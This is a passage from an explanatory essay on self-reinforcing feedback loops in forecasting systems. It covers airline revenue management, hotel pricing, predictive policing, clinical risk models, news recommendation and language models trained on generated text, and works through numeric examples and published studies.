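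The researchers predicted revenue on 30 Air Canada routes from daily revenue on 317 others. They left out routes near the same airports and routes that shared many flights with the 30, because new forecasts for one route can change the seats available on another. They then tested the predictions on 15 six-month periods in which nobody had changed the system. The average error was 1.0 percent for a neural network and 1.1 percent for a linear regression.

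With an error of that size, a method can detect a 2 percent gain but can't measure it precisely. When the researchers artificially raised the revenue from one period by 2 percent, their three best methods estimated the gain at 1.6, 2.5 and 2.6 percent. For a gain of 1 percent, the size that United claimed for Gemini, the estimates ranged from 0.6 to 1.7 percent.

The true uncertainty may be larger. All 15 test periods came from the same 16 months, so they overlapped heavily. The regression's margin of error, about 1.1 percentage points either way at 99 percent confidence, was also calculated as if its errors on different days were unrelated, but a snowstorm or a rival's sale can affect a whole week. By the same reasoning, the 0.2 percent difference in United's test doesn't rule out an effect of 1 percent in either direction.

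A trial can also end too soon. Air Canada planned to run its trial for about six months, but Covid-19 made the results unusable. On a route where forecasts have been falling for years, the new system may need more than six months to collect enough sales at higher fares for its forecasts to recover.

Even an exact figure would include both the benefit of ending the loop and the benefit of better forecasts in general. An airline could separate the two by freezing its old forecasts on some routes and letting them update on others. If protection and revenue fell only where the forecasts kept updating, feedback would be the likely cause. The frozen forecasts would gradually go out of date, so the test would work best while demand was steady.

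### Hotels

*Assessing the Impact* cites four field studies of pricing and revenue management, three of them from the hotel industry. Koushik and colleagues (2012) wrote about price optimization at InterContinental Hotels Group. Pekgün and colleagues (2013) credited better demand management and price optimization with raising revenue at Carlson Rezidor. Lopez Mateos and colleagues (2021) wrote about using field experiments to test revenue strategies.

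A gain from new software, such as the one at China Lodging Group's pilot hotels, isn't evidence of an earlier spiral. The old system might have been losing money because its forecasts reinforced their own errors, but it might also have reacted too slowly to local events, or left prices to managers who guessed badly. To document a spiral, a hotel would need many months of records of its forecasts, offered rates and bookings, showing that high-rate sales fell after the system made cheap rooms easier to get.

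Many hotels quote a "best available rate", the lowest price open to any guest without special conditions, and change it from day to day. Because they offer only one such price at a time, they have no separate count of high-rate guests that could shrink. But a hotel that charges more on busy nights may make a different error and underestimate how much guests care about price, as the shop with quiet and busy weeks did.

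### Since the pandemic

*UP from the Abyss* (Ruhlin, 2022) describes how United "turned off" its forecasts early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when it had far more seats than passengers. During the recovery, analysts relied on features such as blended forecasts because each surge of infections was different from the last. Turning off the forecasts also made sense because sales on nearly empty planes with cheap fares available reveal little about what passengers would have been willing to pay.

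In 2022, United planned to make its forecasts depend on rivals' offers and on its own alternative flights and products. This would address a weakness seen in the MIT simulations, where a competitor's cheap seats could lower an airline's forecast. United also planned continuous pricing, which lets an airline charge amounts between the fixed steps of a fare list. That removes the need to forecast demand for each fare class, but a mistaken demand curve could then cause the same damage as a forecast that was too low for a fare class.

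Amadeus, which sells software to airlines, still describes the basic decision much as Littlewood did in 1972. It sees the most promise for AI in forecasting, dynamic pricing and helping analysts, but this is a supplier's view of what could work and doesn't show what airlines have installed. A better learning algorithm would not by itself have corrected United's forecast for Indianapolis, because without a record of which fares were open, it would also have predicted about 1.8 sales at $526 from the same bookings.

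## Evidence from policing, medicine, recommendation and language models

United's software forecast too few sales at $526 because it ignored which fares were open when customers booked. Systems in other fields similarly ignore how their own actions affect the data they learn from.

| Field | Action | Data it distorts | Mistaken assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policing | Choosing where officers patrol | Crimes that officers discover | Police records show where crime happens |
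| Medicine | Choosing whom to treat | Patients' outcomes | The prediction didn't affect the outcome |
| Recommendation | Choosing what people see | Clicks and viewing time | Clicks show what people like best |
| Language models | Generating text that people publish | Text for training later models | People wrote the text |

Policing has the best field evidence. Most of what researchers know about the other three comes from proofs, simulations and invented examples.

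### Patrols and the crimes they find

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to choose where officers patrol. Residents report some of the recorded crimes, and officers find others on patrol, which can happen only in places they visit.

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) use an urn of colored balls to model records of the crimes that officers find in a city with two districts. The urn holds one ball for each recorded crime, red for district A and black for district B. Each day the police draw a ball, put it back, and send an officer to the matching district. If the officer finds a crime there, the police add another ball of the same color.

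Suppose the districts have equal crime but the urn starts with 60 red balls and 40 black ones. District A gets 60 percent of the patrols, so it produces about 60 percent of the new records. Its share of patrols eventually settles at a random value, usually between 50 and 70 percent, and more patrols don't bring it closer to the correct 50 percent.

Ensign and colleagues prove that if two districts' crime rates differ at all, the district with more crime eventually gets every patrol. In their example, an officer finds a crime on 10 percent of visits to district A and 11 percent of visits to district B, so a fair split would send 52 percent of patrols to B.

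Suppose a police force makes 1,000 patrols a month, split evenly between areas A and B at first and then in proportion to the crimes found in each the previous month. In the first month it finds 50 crimes in A and 55 in B, which matches the true ratio of their crime rates. In the second month it sends 476 patrols to A and 524 to B. Because B now has more patrols as well as a higher crime rate, its share of the crimes found rises to 55 percent. The ratio of B's patrols to A's grows by a factor of 1.1 each month.

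The next table compares this force with one that keeps all its records and starts with 100 crimes on file for each district. Both columns show average results, without random variation.

| Time | B's share of patrols, last month's records | B's share of patrols, all records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 76% | 55% |
| 2 years | 91% | 56% |
| 10 years | over 99.9% | 60% |

The theorem applies to the second force, but that force would need more than two billion years to send 90 percent of its patrols to B, so the department would never notice the runaway feedback. Real systems are closer to the first force because they discard old records. When Ensign and colleagues simulated PredPol, a widely used program, they trained it on the latest 180 days of records.

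They also ran the urn model with crime estimates for Oakland, California, gradually removing old records. In a comparison of the two areas with the most recorded crime, the busier one should have received 56.7 percent of patrols but ended up with nearly all of them.

Reports from residents limit the damage, since people can call the police whether or not an officer is nearby. If the Oakland model gives reports and discoveries equal weight, the paper's formula gives the busier area a share of about 60 percent. But this assumes that residents of every area are equally likely to report crime. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues in which software that used only victims' reports predicted too few hot spots in districts where victims rarely called the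 police.

### Throwing records away

Ensign and colleagues correct the urn model by randomly discarding some discovered crimes, keeping each record from one district with a probability equal to the other district's share of patrols.

Suppose the police make 900 patrols in B and 100 in A, and find 99 crimes in B and 10 in A. They keep a tenth of B's records and nine-tenths of A's, which leaves about 9.9 and 9, the correct ratio of 11 to 10. Survey statisticians do something similar when they give less weight to people they were more likely to interview.

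The police can apply the correction without changing the software, by filtering the data they put into it. In 300 simulated one-year runs of PredPol, the filtered version's patrols fluctuated around the right split. They remained noisy, partly because filtering discards so much data (about 90 of the 109 records in the example above).

The correction also depends on patrols not changing the amount of crime. In the urn model, patrols affect which crimes are recorded but prevent none, so the problem resembles censored demand more than buy-down. If patrols also deter crime, a heavily patrolled district will look safer after the correction than it would be without the patrols.

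### What happened in Oakland, and what didn't

The best-known study of the loop, *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016), simulated it by applying PredPol's published algorithm to Oakland's records of drug crime. For comparison, the study estimated actual drug use from a national health survey and a simulated population that matched the city's residents.

Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but drug arrests were about 200 times as common in two largely non-white and poor areas as elsewhere. For each day of 2011, Lum and Isaac calculated where the algorithm would have sent officers. It would have targeted black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at roughly equal rates.

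In this result, the algorithm reproduced a bias already in the records. There was no feedback, because the simulated patrols added nothing to those records. To test for a loop, Lum and Isaac ran the algorithm again and added 20 percent to the crimes recorded wherever it sent officers. The gap between its predictions for targeted and untargeted areas then kept growing. But they chose the 20 percent themselves, so the simulation shows what happens if patrols find more crime without testing whether they do.

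PredPol responded that its software doesn't predict drug crimes. According to Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, a company representative said that drug crime data is unsuitable because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. This answer is reasonable if patrols have little effect on records of other crimes, or if they reduce those records.

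*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2021) measured that effect in a real deployment. The police force served more than a million people and received a map of 24 small squares per district for each shift. In November 2019, the force added two kinds of burglary to the crimes used for the day-shift predictions, which changed the squares on the map. PredPol kept running the old version in the background. Jabri could therefore compare squares the old version picked while officers were using it with squares it picked after they stopped seeing its choices.

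Patrols reduced serious property and violent crime by about three incidents per 1,000 squares. With 24 squares a day in each district, that is roughly one fewer crime per district every two weeks. Recorded traffic incidents seem to have gone up, probably because officers noticed more of them, although the evidence for this is weaker.

Whether patrols raise or lower the next prediction therefore depends on which crimes the software uses. This force used crimes such as robbery and car theft. Patrols reduced the number of these crimes on record, which lowers the next prediction for the same square and sends officers elsewhere. If the force had used traffic offences, patrols could have raised the next prediction instead, as in the Oakland simulation.

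A loop that corrects itself can still produce unfair outcomes. Jabri found that the patrols widened racial disparities in arrests for serious violent crimes and in traffic incidents. The disparity in violent crime arrests widened because arrests of white people fell.

Jabri's study covers one step of the loop, from patrols to records, and doesn't follow a department through years of retraining. Other field studies are less informative about feedback. A randomized trial by Brantingham, Mohler and colleagues found no sign that arrests were more racially biased on days when software chose the hot spots than on days when human analysts did. But as Semsar and colleagues point out, the trial didn't examine where patrols would concentrate after long use.

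The Markup's *The Disparate Impact of Predictive Policing Software* (2021) reports on 5.9 million PredPol predictions and finds persistent differences in race and income between the neighborhoods the software targeted and those it didn't. But the reporters couldn't establish whether officers had gone to the predicted places. According to *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021), the few departments that answered the question either couldn't recall or said that the predictions had led to no arrests.

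R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6* reports that almost none of about 23,600 software predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, matched a reported crime. This is evidence against a strong self-confirming loop in that city, because there should have been more matches if officers had followed the predictions and found crime wherever they looked.

### The method it replaced

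Police departments sent officers to high-crime areas long before they had prediction software, so a fair test has to compare the software with the older method, hot spots policing, which ranks areas with simple statistics. Semsar and colleagues compared the two in a 300-day simulation of Baltimore and found that hot spots policing had a similar feedback problem. Predictive policing was fairer and more accurate on average, but its bias grew faster, so it might have done worse in a longer simulation.

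In some versions of the simulation, the software sent too many officers to white neighborhoods when Semsar and colleagues trained it on all types of crime from 2018 and 2019. A feedback loop amplifies whatever imbalance it starts with, and Baltimore's records didn't have the same imbalance as Oakland's drug arrests.

### Predictions that prevent themselves

Hospitals use risk scores to decide which patients need treatment. The treatment changes those patients' outcomes, which the hospital may later use to retrain the score.

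*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that warns of septic shock, a dangerous drop in blood pressure caused by infection. Doctors respond to a warning with fluids and a steroid. If the treatment works, the patient's blood pressure never drops, and the warning looks like a false alarm.

Retraining on these records can undo the benefit. Suppose 60 percent of a group of patients would go into shock without early treatment and 20 percent with it, and doctors treat anyone whose predicted risk is above 40 percent. A model trained on old records predicts 60 percent, so doctors treat the whole group and only 20 percent go into shock. The retrained model predicts 20 percent, so doctors stop treating the group and the rate goes back to 60 percent. If the hospital retrains on only the latest records each time, it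 will keep alternating between treating the group and not treating it.

This is a self-defeating forecast. The hospital would have been better off keeping the original model unchanged, even though its predictions were 40 percentage points too high for the patients it helped.

*Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2022) simulated retraining a model on data that its own use had changed, with records from about 130,000 patients in two hospital systems. The researchers divided the records into ten periods, trained a model to predict deaths in intensive care, and simulated doctors using it in the next period. For some patients whose deaths the model had correctly predicted, they changed the recorded outcome to survival. They then retrained the model and repeated the process.

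*Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care* (2023) reports that one round of retraining cut the model's specificity by 9 to 39 percent. Specificity here is the share of survivors for whom the model raises no alarm when it is set to catch 90 percent of deaths. In an example from an earlier version of the paper, doctors saved only 5 percent of the patients whose deaths the model had correctly predicted. The retrained model's specificity was 0.27, compared with 0.44 for a model whose predictions nobody had acted on, so false alarms rose from 56 to 73 per hundred survivors.

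This effect is surprisingly large for so few saved lives, and another assumption may explain part of it. The simulation assumed that 1 percent of the patients whom the model correctly judged to be safe died because staff paid them less attention. These patients look low-risk in the data, so a model that has to catch 90 percent of all deaths may have to flag many more patients who survive.

Vaid and colleagues tried two remedies, recording which patients had been treated because of a prediction and dropping those patients from the training data. Neither restored the lost specificity. Dropping the patients removes the misleading outcomes but also removes many of the sickest people, whose data the model needs most.

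A deployed model can also corrupt the training data for a different model. In another simulation, doctors first used a model that predicted kidney injury, which often comes before death in intensive care. A new model then trained to predict deaths had 8 to 15 percent lower specificity than it would otherwise have had. A hospital could therefore have this problem even with a model it has never used before.

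### Predictions that come true because doctors believe them

Balcarcel and colleagues also describe a loop that runs in the opposite direction. ECMO is a machine that adds oxygen to a patient's blood outside the body. It is scarce and can cause serious complications, so in their example a hospital offers it only to patients with at least a 10 percent chance of survival. A model predicts a 9 percent chance for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. These patients die without getting ECMO, so after retraining the model predicts that none will survive.

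These numbers are hypothetical, but the problem is familiar. If ECMO improved until a third of such patients would survive with it, the hospital's records would still show no survivors, because nobody in the group gets the treatment. An airline that always sells the low fare also cannot find out who would have paid more.

Freezing the model, which would have helped with septic shock, doesn't help here. The original prediction of 9 percent is already below the cutoff.

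Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prove that a model can do this kind of harm and appear to perform better afterwards. In their main example, a hospital reduces the number of people with advanced cancer who get radiotherapy by treating only those with the best predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumors. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the patients who would have benefited most.

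Suppose the two groups are equal in size, with these chances of surviving six months:

| Tumor | With radiotherapy | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 60% | 60% |
| Fast-growing | 40% | 20% |

Half of all patients survived when the hospital treated everybody, but 40 percent survive under the new policy. Yet the model now separates the groups better, because the difference in survival between them has grown from 20 percentage points to 40. Researchers often judge a medical model by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, counting ties as half. The AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71.

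The proof covers a simple case in which, before the model, doctors treated either everyone or no one, and the model divides patients into two groups. In that case, if treatment never hurts anyone and the hospital reserves it for patients the model predicts will do well, the AUC can't fall.

By the same logic, a model's AUC can fall because the model is helping patients. If doctors used to treat nobody and now use the model to give high-risk patients a helpful treatment, those patients no longer do so much worse than the rest, and the AUC falls. A hospital that withdrew every model with a falling AUC would therefore withdraw some of its most useful models.

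At first, comparing predicted survival with actual survival would expose the radiotherapy model's error. It predicts that 40 percent of patients with fast-growing tumors will survive, but only 20 percent do. After retraining, the model predicts 20 percent, the hospital continues to withhold treatment, and 20 percent survive, so the check no longer reveals a problem. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that when a model's percentages are right both before and after deployment, using it has changed nothing. In this hospital, the harmful policy has become permanent and the model is at a stable point.

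One alternative is to predict each patient's outcome with and without the treatment, much as United's new system forecasts demand according to which fares are open. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend this approach but note that it works best with data from randomized trials. With ordinary records, researchers have to account for everything that influenced both the doctor's choice and the outcome. Balcarcel and colleagues also suggest randomly assigning whole hospitals or wards to use the model, which would measure its effect on patients directly but can take years.

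Better records would also help. *When Prediction Shapes the Future* (Xie, Zhang and Cheung, 2026) proposes storing each forecast with the model version, the rule for acting on the forecast, and the action people took. The paper acknowledges that such records can't show what would have happened under a different action.

### Clicks and what people get to see

People can click only on what a platform shows them. If the platform trains on those clicks as a measure of what people like, it will tend to recommend the same things again.

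Suppose a news site shows two stories to 1,000 readers. Everybody looks at the top story, and half of them also look at the second. Of the readers who look at a story, 10 percent click on story A and 12 percent on story B. If A starts at the top, it gets 100 clicks and B gets 60, but if B starts at the top, it gets 120 and A gets 50. A site that ranks stories by clicks therefore keeps whichever story it started with at the top, even though it gets 170 clicks in total with B first and only 160 with A first.

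The solution is similar to the one for patrols. The site should divide each story's clicks by the number of people who looked at it, which gives click rates of 10 and 12 percent. It usually can't observe who looked, but it can find out how much the top position affects clicks by swapping the stories' positions for a random group of readers.

This works because a story's position affects whether people notice it, not how much they like it. In Hardt's example of a video platform, promotion makes people watch for longer, so dividing by the number of viewers would not be enough. His theorem about stable signals covers that case, but he doesn't test it on real viewers. The theorem also assumes that feedback changes smoothly with the prediction, whereas on the news site a tiny change in predicted clicks can swap the top two stories.

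Google's search suggestions may have distorted the data used by Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu outbreaks from the number of people searching for flu-related terms. The service overestimated outbreaks from 2011 to 2014. Lum and Isaac write that many people blame a change to the suggestions, which had begun offering flu-related searches to people who weren't ill. The service counted the resulting searches as signs of flu.

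This shows how a recommendation can contaminate data, but the loop is incomplete because high flu estimates didn't make Google suggest even more flu searches.

### Language models that learn from their own text

Language models learn from large collections of text, some of which now comes from earlier models. Hardt cites 2024 studies by Shumailov, Alemohammad, Dohmatob and their colleagues, which found that models can lose variety or degenerate in other ways when each one trains on the output of the one before. The problem became known as model collapse.

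One cause is that a random sample can miss rare words. Suppose a model's training set consists of 100 words sampled at random from its predecessor's output, and a certain word makes up 1 percent of that output. There is a 37 percent chance that the sample doesn't include the word. If that happens, the new model never uses it, so no later model can learn it. Other rare words disappear in the same way until very few are left. Larger samples slow this down but don't stop it.

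The danger is greatest when a model trains only on generated text, but developers usually have human text too. In 2024, Bertrand et al. and Gerstgrasser et al. showed that training can remain stable if developers add new human text or keep the old. If 10 of the 100 words in each training set come from people, a lost word has about a 10 percent chance of returning each round.

Hardt's 2026 paper gives a more general account. Let $P^*$ be the distribution of words in human text, $P_t$ the distribution that the current model produces, and $\lambda$ the share of the next training set that the model wrote. With unlimited data, the next model matches its training set exactly, so

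$$P_{t+1} - P^* = \lambda\,(P_t - P^*).$$

If humans wrote a tenth of the text, each round removes a tenth of the remaining error, so less than a tenth of the original error is left after 22 rounds.

The human share can shrink over time, as long as it doesn't shrink too fast. If the shares are ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, the error still goes to zero, but if they are ¼, ⅑, ¹⁄₁₆ and so on, about half of it remains forever.

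Developers who keep all their old training data reduce error more slowly. If every new batch is one-tenth human text, halving the error takes about a thousand times as many rounds as they have already completed. This matters less when the original collection is human text, because there is little error to remove and keeping the collection ensures that rare words never leave the training data.

Hardt assumes unlimited data, so his equation leaves out the sampling that causes words to disappear. According to the equation, a model trained without human text stays the same. The equation therefore explains why human text corrects an existing error, but the word example is needed to explain how errors arise.

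By 2026, there is good reason to think that training on generated text is safe in moderation. The more useful questions are how much human text remains in the training data and how people select the generated text. Selection matters because people publish only some of what models write. Xie and colleagues note that training on data selected by a model can strengthen biases already in the data.

Suppose human writers use two phrasings equally often, but a filter keeps generated sentences with the first phrasing twice as often as those with the second. Without human text in the training data, the first phrasing takes over completely, just as district B got nearly all the patrols. If a tenth of each training set is human text, the first phrasing's share settles at about 90 percent. If half is human text, the share settles at 64 percent. Human text prevents a collapse here, but the bias remains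 until somebody fixes the filter.

### Copying an error and causing one

A language model can inherit its predecessor's mistakes even if nobody acts on the predecessor's output, because that output goes directly into the next training set. In the spiral-down effect, by contrast, the data get worse only after the airline's forecast changes which fares are on sale and customers respond.

The problem is easier to solve for language models than for airlines, because human text written before the models existed doesn't depend on anything they do, and developers can always return to it. An airline's old records become less useful as its customers change. To get new data unaffected by buy-down, in which customers who would have paid more choose the low fare, the airline has to close that fare and see who still buys.

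It also has to use those data differently. If the airline with fifty flexible customers closes the low fare on every tenth flight and adds the results to its other records, a tenth of its records will correctly show fifty high-fare customers. But at fares of 400 and 100, Littlewood's rule uses the 0.75 quantile, so high counts in a tenth of the records don't stop protection on the other flights from falling to zero.

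The same share of human text would steadily correct a language model, because the model's own output, with enough data, only repeats its errors. Each ordinary flight, however, gives the airline a count ten below its protection level. To correct its forecast, the airline would have to exclude those flights and use only the closed ones.
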